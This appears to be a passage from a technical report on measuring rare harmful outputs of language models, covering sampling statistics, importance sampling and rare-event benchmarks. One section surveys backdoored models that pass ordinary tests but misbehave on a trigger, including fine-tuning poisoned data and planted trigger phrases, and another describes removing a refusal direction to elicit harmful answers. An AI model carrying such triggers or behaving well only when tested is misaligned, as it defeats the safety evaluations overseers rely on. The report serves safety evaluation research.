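A brief literature search found no study that regresses the probability of a rare output on a safety factor or a persona score. The closest is *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a harmful direction in a model's activations to search for harmful outputs. It builds answers token by token, favouring openings that are probable and close to that direction. If an opening is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so adding up the probabilities of separate harmful openings gives a lower bound on the probability of harm for a given prompt. This bound could refute a claim that Model A's failures are rare, but it can't support one. The method also doesn't compare models with high and low scores.

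The closest data come from Angell and colleagues, who compared most likely answers with repeatedly sampled ones for Llama-3.1-8B and four other small open models. They used 313 harmful requests, none of them a jailbreak, and sampled about 3.1 million answers per model.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
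| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% (52 of 313) | 99.5% | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% (5) | 74.0% | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% (5) | 63.9% | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% (3) | 27.1% | 28 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% (1) | 17.9% | 56 |

The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Llama-3.2-1B is worst on both and Olmo-3-7B is best. The only difference is that repeated sampling separates Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tie on the other measure. With only five models, though, two unrelated measures would agree this well about one time in 60.

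Checking only the most likely answer finds far fewer harmful answers than repeated sampling does. Olmo-3-7B's most likely answer was harmful for one request, but repeated sampling produced harmful answers to 56. The ratio between the two measures also varies across models, so no single correction factor converts one into the other. Llama-3.2-1B's ratio of 6 is low partly because a share can't exceed 100%, but the other four ratios still differ by a factor of two.

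The last four models each have between one and five harmful answers among their most likely answers. If we treat the 313 requests as a sample from a larger set, the 95% intervals for the rate of harmful answers overlap, running from about 0.5% to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.01% to 1.8% for Olmo-3-7B. Two more harmful answers from Phi-4 would have tied it with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The single-answer test can reliably separate Llama-3.2-1B from the rest, but its ranking of the other four could easily have been different with other requests.

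Angell and colleagues also found that the ranking of models depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama's 8B model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this reversed after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model has a few fairly risky requests and the other has many slightly risky ones.

For example, suppose one model has a query risk of 1 in 100 on a tenth of requests and zero on the rest, while a second has a query risk of 1 in 10,000 on half of requests and zero on the rest. After 100 samples per request, the first model has given a harmful answer to about 6% of requests and the second to 0.5%. After 10,000 samples, the figures are 10% and 32%, so the second model looks worse, even though the first model's tail probability, which is its average query risk, is still 20 times higher. The share of requests that ever draw a harmful answer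 is therefore a different quantity from the one in Model A's claim.

Some of the increase under repeated sampling could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would produce at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. The Olmo-3-7B result limits how much false alarms can explain. Even if every Olmo answer flagged as harmful were a false alarm, the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms spread evenly over the requests would affect about 18% of them, compared with the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge could be less accurate on Llama's answers, but its false-alarm rate would have to be several times higher to account for the Llama result.

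These data compare one harm rate with another and contain no factor scores. A factor score based on thousands of questions would probably be less noisy than a rate based on a handful of harmful answers. But the comparison is easier in another way than the one Model A's developer needs, because both rates use the same requests, the same judge and the same kind of harm. The developer wants to use flattery, invented sources and other common misbehaviour to predict endorsements of mass killing in everyday conversation. If the level of risk is hard to infer in the easier case, there is little reason to expect a factor score to predict it in the harder one.

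### Models that misbehave only on cue

The largest underpredictions would come from models that behave well on ordinary tests but badly when a prompt contains a particular cue. Researchers have built many such models. The 2025 paper that first reported emergent misalignment included one, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched that of the original GPT-4o. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When a question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime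 industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

The other experiments follow the same pattern with different training data and cues.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 helpful answers | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
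| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code does little damage when presented as teaching material. The finding held on the standard questions, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to such prompts only 0.3% of the time.

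A cue's effect on the tail probability depends on how often the cue occurs. If a quarter of answers are harmful when it is present, it must appear in fewer than one in 250,000 prompts for the overall rate to stay below one in a million. At the 0.41% that remained after corrective training, the limit is one in 4,100 prompts. Requests for output in a code format are probably more common than either limit. (These rates are for misaligned answers of all kinds, so the rate for endorsing mass killing would be lower.)

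One of the models comes close to the event in Model A's claim. In an earlier study, Betley and other colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When prompts asked for that format in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the model gave misaligned answers 11% of the time and, when asked its name, called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies. It behaved normally when prompts didn't ask for the format.

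Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the odd answers to the instruction so that the model doesn't learn to give them generally. They trained ten models this way, differing only in their random seeds, and set aside one in which the method had failed. Without an instruction, most of the others rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even in the unusual format. With the original instruction, they did so in nearly all replies, and they also did so in a substantial share of replies when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies. Models with the same training and similar results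 on ordinary questions can thus behave very differently when the prompt contains a cue.

Su and colleagues deliberately planted triggers in models by fine-tuning them. For each of three characters, they used 500 examples with a rare word or phrase at the start of the prompt and an answer in character, and 500 examples with no trigger and a harmless answer. Without the trigger, the models refused 92–97% of malicious instructions. With the trigger and a prompt that suited the character, they gave usable harmful help in 44–95% of cases. The rate was highest for the evil character, at 89% for Llama-3.1-8B and 95% for Qwen2.5-14B.

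The persona scores in Su and colleagues' experiments changed along with the behaviour. In the evil version of Qwen2.5-14B, activations along the evil direction stayed near the baseline without a trigger and rose sharply with one. A developer who scored every answer in live use might notice such a switch, even though the average score from pre-release tests did not reveal it.

Researchers created all these models on purpose, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Dubiński and colleagues argue that it could arise by accident, because any bad examples in real training data are mixed with far more good ones. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training on human preferences.

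A predictive test could easily have no models with conditional failures in its pool. If one model in 100 had a hidden cue, a pool of forty would have a 67% chance of containing no such model, and the worst underprediction would look reassuringly small. Even if the pool contained one, its measured tail probability would be high only if the tester's prompts included the cue. The tester could add models with known triggers to see how far off the line can be, but this wouldn't show how often to expect such errors.

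### Risk scales for suicide and violence

Psychiatrists have long used scores to predict rare events such as suicide, and their results show that a valid predictor can still miss many cases. Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, combined 37 studies covering about 315,000 patients, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. The odds of suicide were nearly five times higher in the high-risk groups than in the lower-risk groups, yet 44% of suicides occurred in the lower-risk groups because those groups were much larger. Results varied widely between studies. Over about five years, the suicide rate was 5.5% in high-risk groups and 0.9% in lower-risk groups. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies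 and found that machine learning did no better than the traditional scales. A scale can catch more cases by labelling almost everyone high-risk. In *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, one scale missed only two of 18 suicides, but it rated just 11% of the patients who did not die by suicide as low-risk. Two stricter scales put 12 and 15 of the 18 in the low-risk group.

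Some scales do identify a group with a low rate. In *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, a short questionnaire classed 2,288 discharged patients as low-risk, and only eight of them had a conviction for violence within a year. That is an excellent result for a psychiatric service, but one in 286 is still about 3,500 times Model A's target of one in a million.

The comparison with patients is imperfect. Patients in high-risk groups often receive closer care, which may prevent some suicides and make the scales look less accurate than they are. A developer can also test the same model 10,000 times under identical conditions, which doctors can't do with a patient, and can alter the model so that harmful answers become common enough to count.

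## Estimating rare harmful answers to a given prompt

Model A's developer can also measure the tail directly, one prompt at a time. The simplest way to estimate a prompt's query risk is to sample many answers to it from the model and count the harmful ones.

### Plain sampling and the rule of three

If the query risk is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

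$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who samples 300 answers to a query and finds them all harmless can put the query risk below one in 100 with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million harmless answers.

A single harmful answer raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would then need 4.7 million answers with no second failure. The developer has to choose the number of answers in advance, because if it plans for three million and extends the run only after one failure, a model whose true risk is exactly one in a million will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

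Estimating the risk takes even more answers than bounding it. With $n$ answers and a risk of $p$, plain sampling has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so measuring a risk of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million answers to one prompt.

### Drawing answers from an altered model

Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a proposal model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. Write $p(y \mid c)$ for the probability that Model A gives answer $y$ to prompt $c$, and $q(y \mid c)$ for the same probability under the proposal model. The developer draws $k$ answers from the proposal model and computes

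$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}\, J(y_i),$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict, as before, and the ratio is the answer's weight. If the proposal model gives some answer 1,000 times as often as Model A does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an event. Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, which the developer can get by running the finished text through each model.

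The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated runs equals the true query risk. This follows because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\hat Q(c)\big] = \sum_y q(y \mid c)\,\frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}\,J(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid c)\,J(y) = Q(c).$$

The cancellation works only if the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that Model A can.

Suppose Model A could give just two harmful answers to a certain prompt, and the developer draws 1,000 answers from a proposal model.

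| Harmful answer | Probability under Model A | Probability under the proposal model | Weight | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open praise for a massacre | 6 in 10 million | 30% | 0.000002 | 310 |
| A philosophical case for one | 3 in 10 million | 5% | 0.000006 | 48 |

The estimate is (310 × 0.000002 + 48 × 0.000006) / 1,000, or 9.1 in 10 million. The true value is 9 in 10 million. With plain sampling, the developer would have to sample more than a million answers, on average, to see one harmful answer.

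The ideal proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as Model A gives them. One sample would then be enough, because every weight would equal the query risk. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the query risk, but real proposal models can be judged against it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of an answer's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the one sampled from. For a rare event, the target is the ideal proposal, and *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) arrives at the same requirement.

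For plain sampling at a risk of one in a million, $e^{D}$ is one million. For a proposal model, small mismatches at each token add up. If the average log-ratio is 0.03 per token and answers are 200 tokens long, $D$ is 6 and about 400 samples are enough. At 0.07 per token, $D$ is 14 and the developer needs 1.2 million samples, which is no better than plain sampling.

### Building the proposal model

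Angell and colleagues build their proposal models by steering. For harmful requests, they weaken the model's tendency to refuse. They find a refusal direction $r$, along which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and remove part of it at every layer and token:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\, r r^{\top} h.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\lambda = 1$ the direction is fully removed. For flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues instead add persona directions like those Chen, Arditi and colleagues built. Model A's everyday prompts contain little for it to refuse, so its developer would probably need a persona direction too. Angell and colleagues did not test a persona direction for endorsements of violence.

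Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the proposal model less like the original, so the weights become more uneven. Two adjustments bring it closer again. In mixing, the proposal model chooses each token from a blend of the steered and original probabilities,

$$(1-\alpha)\,q(\text{token}) + \alpha\,p(\text{token}).$$

In switching, the steered model writes the first $t$ tokens and the original model writes the rest. The later tokens keep their original probabilities, so they add no variation to the weights. Switching suits cases where the harm depends on how the answer begins, such as when it opens by agreeing to help.

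To choose $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $t$, Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. They generate a pilot batch of answers under randomly chosen settings, judge them, and compute for every combination of settings $\phi$ on a grid

$$\hat L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,J(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i \mid c),$$

where $w_i$ is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the pilot mixture. The combination with the lowest value gives the highest probability to the pilot's harmful answers, with the most weight on those that the original model is most likely to give. Scoring another combination takes one pass over the existing text and no new samples. The researchers did this on 10% of the requests and used the winning proposal model for all of them, drawing 1,000 answers per request, judging each one and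 reweighting.

Here the latent direction only determines where to sample, and the weights correct for that choice, so a low score doesn't have to rule out harm as it did in the developer's original argument. If the direction has little to do with harm, the estimate becomes noisier but stays correct on average. The developer also doesn't have to assume that harm depends only on the score or that high scores are rare.

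### Agreement with brute force

Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling estimates with plain sampling of 10,000 answers per request, using the five small models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. The two methods agreed closely for most requests. The researchers report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. When they compared several steering strengths, the settings chosen by the cross-entropy method gave the smallest error for every model.

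They also tested two of the models for flattery, with 20 leading questions, and for invented facts, with another 20. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer. In another test, they picked the rewording with the highest estimated risk for each of 100 requests and sampled 100 answers to it from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests, so the estimates identified riskier prompts.

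None of these checks tests risks as low as Model A's target. With 10,000 answers, the smallest nonzero estimate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the target. Even at that level, the estimate is a poor reference, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any risk from about 2.5 to 560 in a million.

The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers. That excludes 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, including most of those with very low risk. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included. If it is included, the brute-force figure is at least ten times too high, and a correct importance sampling estimate would look wrong.

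Some published estimates are far too small for the researchers to check. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, so plain sampling would need about 200 billion answers to find one that is harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero on the same request but 14% on a reworded version.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the method while testing their own competing method. They drew 1,024 answers per run from Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the results of five runs.

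| Category of request | Harmful answers, plain sampling | Estimate from importance sampling | Harmful answers from the proposal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling with the same number of answers would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. However, proposal models are meant to give harmful answers more often than the original model, and the last column shows that these gave them less often in two of the three categories. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned version of the method. It is better evidence that tuning can fail, and a developer without a brute-force figure for comparison might not notice.

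A second test by Liu and colleagues used a tiny story-writing model and a toxic event with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Of the proposal model's stories, 45% were toxic. The average estimate over 40 runs was 1.7 in 100,000, within the uncertainty of the reference value, which rested on only 13 events. Single runs were much less reliable than this average. Their standard deviation was 3.7 in 100,000, higher than the roughly 2.9 in 100,000 that plain sampling would have had with the same number of stories.

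### Harm that the proposal model seldom produces

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many runs, but a developer usually does only one run. Suppose that Model A can give a third harmful answer to the prompt in the earlier example, an endorsement of mass killing written as a comment in computer code. Model A gives this answer 4 times in a million, and the proposal model gives it 10 times in a million. Steering has made the answer more common, but it increased the frequency of the other two harmful answers far more.

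The true query risk is now 4.9 in a million. In 99% of runs, the 1,000 samples contain no code comment and the estimate stays near 0.9 in a million, which would meet Model A's target. In the other 1%, the code comment appears with a weight of 0.4 and raises the estimate to about 400 in a million. The estimate is correct on average, but in almost every run it is only about a fifth of the true risk.

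*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Steering is likely to cause it when the steering direction represents only some kinds of harm, as the earlier results on bad medical advice and insecure code suggest. The cross-entropy method can't fix it, because the method can use only the harmful answers that appear in the pilot batch. Yang and colleagues add that Angell and colleagues need harmful examples to build the steering direction and tune the proposal model, and that finding such examples can itself be a rare-event problem. If no harmful answers appear, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this as a common failure in the related problem of random inputs.

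Liu and colleagues deliberately created under-coverage by tuning proposal models to produce highly toxic stories, then reusing the same samples after lowering the threshold for toxicity. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method differed from the reference by 3% at the original threshold, but was 58% too low at the lowest threshold. A developer who tunes a proposal model to produce open praise for massacres, and later decides to count veiled approval as harmful too, should therefore build a new proposal model.

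The usual warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

computed over the harmful answers. It equals their number if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single answer dominates. In Liu and colleagues' rerun on disinformation, about 24 harmful answers per run had an effective sample size of 6. For illegal goods, it was 1.

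A high effective sample size gives little reassurance that an estimate is accurate, though a low one is a good reason to distrust it. In the example, a run that misses the code comment has 358 harmful answers and an effective sample size of 278. Its ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.0 in a million, well below the true rate of 4.9 in a million. When a run finds the code comment, the effective sample size falls to 1. In the story test, importance sampling had an effective sample size of 747 but was still less precise than plain sampling.

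Using several proposal models is a stronger check, especially if the developer builds them in different ways. Angell and colleagues mention prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders as alternatives to their steering method. If one proposal model gives a much higher estimate than another, the developer should read the answers that raised the estimate, because they may contain a kind of harm that the other model rarely produces.

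The developer can also combine samples from different proposal models. Suppose a second proposal model, steered towards harmful code, produces the code comment 20% of the time. If half the samples come from each model, the combined probability of the code comment is 10%, and its weight falls from 0.4 to 0.00004. A run of 1,000 samples would contain about 100 code comments, and the estimate would be close to 4.9 in a million. Agreement between proposal models is less informative than disagreement, since all of them could miss the same kind of harm.

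A confidence bound that allows for under-coverage requires many samples. Suppose the developer mixes the steered and original models equally for the first ten tokens, then switches to the original. Each of those ten tokens can at most double the weight, so no weight exceeds $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In the worst case, all of Model A's harmful answers have this weight, so the proposal model gives them 1,024 times less often than Model A does. If none of $k$ samples is harmful, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of $3 \times 1{,}024 / k$, so a limit of one in a million takes about three billion samples.

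Without independent reason to think that the proposal model covers every important kind of harm, importance sampling therefore gives only an estimate, and plain sampling is the easier way to get a confidence bound. Importance sampling is better suited to refuting a claim that the risk is below the target. If the developer finds distinct answers that people agree are harmful, and their probabilities under Model A add up to more than one in a million, the prompt's query risk is certainly above the target.

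### Judge errors at low rates

Better sampling doesn't reduce the judge's errors. The estimator converges to the probability that the judge flags an answer. With the judge from the earlier example, which wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate for even a perfectly safe prompt would be 100 times Model A's target.

False alarms are rare in a run of importance sampling, but even one can make the estimate far too high. Suppose half of the proposal model's answers are ordinary and harmless, while nearly all of Model A's are. The ordinary answers then have an average weight of 2. One false alarm among 1,000 samples therefore adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the target. Each instance of open praise in the example adds only 2 in a billion. With the same judge, about one run in 20 would contain such a false alarm.

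People can correct these errors by reading only the flagged answers, starting with those that have the largest weights, since a few of them may account for most of the estimate. With plain sampling, the judge would raise about 300 false alarms in three million harmless answers. If people read all 300 and find none harmful, the developer can apply the rule of three as though the judge had raised no alarms, provided the judge doesn't miss harmful answers.

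Misses are harder to correct because nobody reads the answers that the judge passes. If the judge misses half of every kind of harmful answer, the estimate is half as large as it should be, which is a small error when estimates can be wrong by factors of ten. If it never detects endorsements in code comments, the estimate omits them. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges can make mistakes and that a strongly misaligned model could produce harm that goes undetected.

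The judge must also be suited to the event being estimated. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a small fine-tuned model that grades how much an answer would help a malicious user. An endorsement of mass killing might count as the event in Model A's claim without helping anyone, so the developer would need a different judge and would have to measure that judge's errors.

### Other ways to reach the tail

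Liu and colleagues' own method, Weighted Ensemble, samples many answers in parallel from the original model rather than a proposal model. Every few tokens, it sorts the partial answers into groups. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, suppose 98 of 100 equally weighted partial answers begin with a refusal and two are ambiguous. Resampling might produce 50 of each, with a weight of 0.0196 for each refusal and 0.0004 for each ambiguous answer. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

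The groups are based on the model's activations early in the answer and on the judge's score later. As with steering, the internal signal guides the search, and a poor choice of signal makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Weighted Ensemble was wrong by 14–26% on the three categories of request in the rerun. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the versions that used activations stayed within about 3% of the reference. But the best version still needed about half as many samples as plain sampling in the main story test, and a reduction of that size would leave Model A's developer with an enormous number of answers to generate.

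Yang and colleagues keep importance sampling but train the proposal model instead of steering it. They reward the model for a signal related to the event, which they can compute even when the event doesn't occur, and penalise it for departing from the original model. The penalty increases when the effective sample size falls. They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between one in a billion and one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

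This is the best evidence that importance sampling can work for probabilities below one in a million, though it is much easier to define whether a token appears than whether a response endorses violence. The estimates are also rough. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate and event probabilities below one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. With errors that large, Model A's true risk could be above one in a million even if the estimate were one in ten million.

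Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain sampling, in which each new answer is a revision of the last. They choose a score $\phi(y)$ for every answer and sample from a tilted distribution,

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \mathrm{E}_p\big[e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\big].$$

A negative $\lambda$ makes high scores more common. To produce a revision, the method cuts the current answer at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. With a negative $\lambda$, it always accepts a revision that raises the score. If the score falls, it accepts with a probability that shrinks as the drop grows. At $\lambda = -2$, it accepts a revision that lowers the score by 1 with a probability of 14%.

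Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of $\lambda$, from mild to strong, and combine them with ordinary samples. They estimate the unknown normalising constants $Z(\lambda)$ jointly from all the samples, then reweight the samples to recover probabilities under the original model. (With the persona score as $\phi$, $Z(\lambda)$ is the same kind of average that the Chernoff bound requires.) Neighbouring distributions must overlap, or the samples can't link the tail to ordinary answers. The researchers also compare parallel chains and discard those that haven't settled on the same distribution.

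The researchers estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chains reached readability scores that plain sampling never produced and made it possible to estimate densities orders of magnitude lower. Some tail estimates changed by nearly 100% when the chains were made twice as long, so the researchers describe these estimates as probably of the right order of magnitude. Some strongly tilted chains also got stuck on repetitive nonsense.

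The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could use it on a model whose weights they can't see. But it doesn't work if the score is just harmful or harmless, because a chain then can't approach harm gradually. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a graded score that correlates with the event instead. They tested only readability and the probability of the text, but a developer with access to the activations could use a persona score, which is also graded. Chains guided by a persona score would seldom find harmful answers that score low on it.

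Yang and colleagues report that Dorman and colleagues' method found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small revisions, which make it hard to reach a rare kind of answer that has no intermediate versions.

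## Estimating rare failures over random inputs

Suppose Model A's developer serves it at temperature zero, so each prompt always gets the same answer. The tail probability is then the share of everyday prompts whose answer endorses mass killing. If that share is one in a million, the developer may never come across such a prompt. The proposal models used for fixed prompts don't help, because they need a prompt to start from. The developer has to estimate how common the failing prompts are, ideally without having to find any.

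### A benchmark with known answers

Testing such methods requires rare events whose true probabilities are known. The ARC experiments mentioned at the start, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used three small language models with one, two and four layers.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The event is that a particular target token $t$ has the highest logit, so that it comes out at temperature zero. If $\ell_i(c)$ is the logit of token $i$ after prompt $c$, the probability to estimate is

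$$p = \Pr_{c \sim D}\big[\ell_t(c) > \ell_i(c)\ \text{for every } i \ne t\big].$$

Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions of prompts, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code that ends in a colon, and random English words. They drew each token independently, so the prompts read like gibberish, but the exact probability of any prompt is the product of its token probabilities.

The true probabilities came from running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. The tests used up to 256 target tokens per setting, all with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Model A's target of one in a million lies within this range. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times. With that budget, plain sampling would miss a one-in-a-million event 94% of the time.

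The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of 48%. For a token with a probability of one in ten million, the standard error is about 5%.

### Searching for the failing prompts

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods apply importance sampling to prompts. They leave the model unchanged, draw prompts from an altered distribution on which the model outputs the target token more often, and reweight as before.

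Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) alters each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token $x$ at position $i$ would raise the target's logit on average. If this effect is $s_i(x)$ and the token's original probability is $p_i(x)$, the altered distribution is

$$q_i(x) \propto p_i(x)\, e^{s_i(x)/T}.$$

With $T = 1$, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about seven times as common relative to a token that doesn't affect the logit. The method alternates between drawing batches of prompts and updating the token effects. It can't represent the effects of combinations of tokens, such as when the model outputs the target only if the last two tokens of the prompt match.

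Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) uses the target's logit for the whole prompt instead, so it can account for combinations of tokens. It takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change. Dorman and colleagues' chains work similarly but revise answers rather than prompts.

If neither search finds a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Any search for an input with a particular hash would fail because finding one is computationally infeasible, but the probability is easy to estimate as $2^{-256}$ by treating the hash as random. A search would also miss a failure that occurs only when the input solves a cryptographic puzzle.

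### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts and extrapolate, so they need no example of the event. The simpler one, Gaussian logit difference, records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The event occurs when the gap closes, and the method reads the probability of this off the gap's mean and standard deviation by assuming a normal distribution. (In practice, Wu and Hilton use a similar formula with constants that they fit to the true probabilities.)

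Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) uses the covariance of the activations. Just before computing its logits, the model has a vector $v$ of 512 activations. QLD records this vector for $n$ ordinary prompts, computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and whitens the vectors:

$$u = A^{-1}(v - \mu), \qquad AA^{\top} = \Sigma.$$

The whitened coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they don't correlate with one another. Let $S$ be the region of whitened space in which the target has the highest logit. QLD finds the point in $S$ closest to the origin, which would be the most likely way to produce the target if the activations were normal. It then splits each $u$ into a part $a$ along the direction of that point and a remainder $b$. Finally, it combines the $a$ from every prompt with the $b$ from every prompt and computes the share of combinations that fall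 in $S$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\big\}.$$

With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the number of prompts used to compute the reference values. Sorting the values of $a$ lets the method count the successes without checking each combination.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when $a$ and $b$ are both large, and each is large for one prompt in 740. If they are independent, the probability is 1.8 in a million. The sample contains about 88 prompts with a large $a$ and 88 with a large $b$, and probably none with both. Pairing every sampled $a$ with every sampled $b$ gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which 88 × 88 = 7,744 produce the target, matching the true probability of 1.8 in a million.

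Whitening guarantees only that $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated. Suppose one in 100 of the prompts with a large $a$ also has a large $b$. The true probability is then about 14 in a million, more than seven times the estimate of 1.8 in a million, yet the sample would contain only about one prompt with both, too few to affect the correlation noticeably. If large values of $a$ and $b$ never occur together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is the same.

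QLD therefore relies on much the same inference as Model A's developer: that a score along one direction and the remainder are independent in the tail because they are uncorrelated across ordinary prompts. The benchmark is easier than the developer's problem, because QLD uses a direction chosen for the specific event, using the weights that turn activations into logits. The developer has to use a harm score or persona direction built without any example of Model A endorsing mass killing.

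QLD also saves samples only if the event depends on both parts. For normally distributed parts and an event with a probability of one in a million, Wu and Hilton calculate that QLD needs about a thousand samples if the event depends equally on $a$ and $b$, about 2,200 if $b$ has twice the weight of $a$, and a million if only $a$ matters. If harm depended on the persona score alone, recombination would be no better than plain sampling.

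### The 2024 results and their calibration

Wu and Hilton score each estimate $\hat p$ by its Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives averages over the eight prompt distributions.

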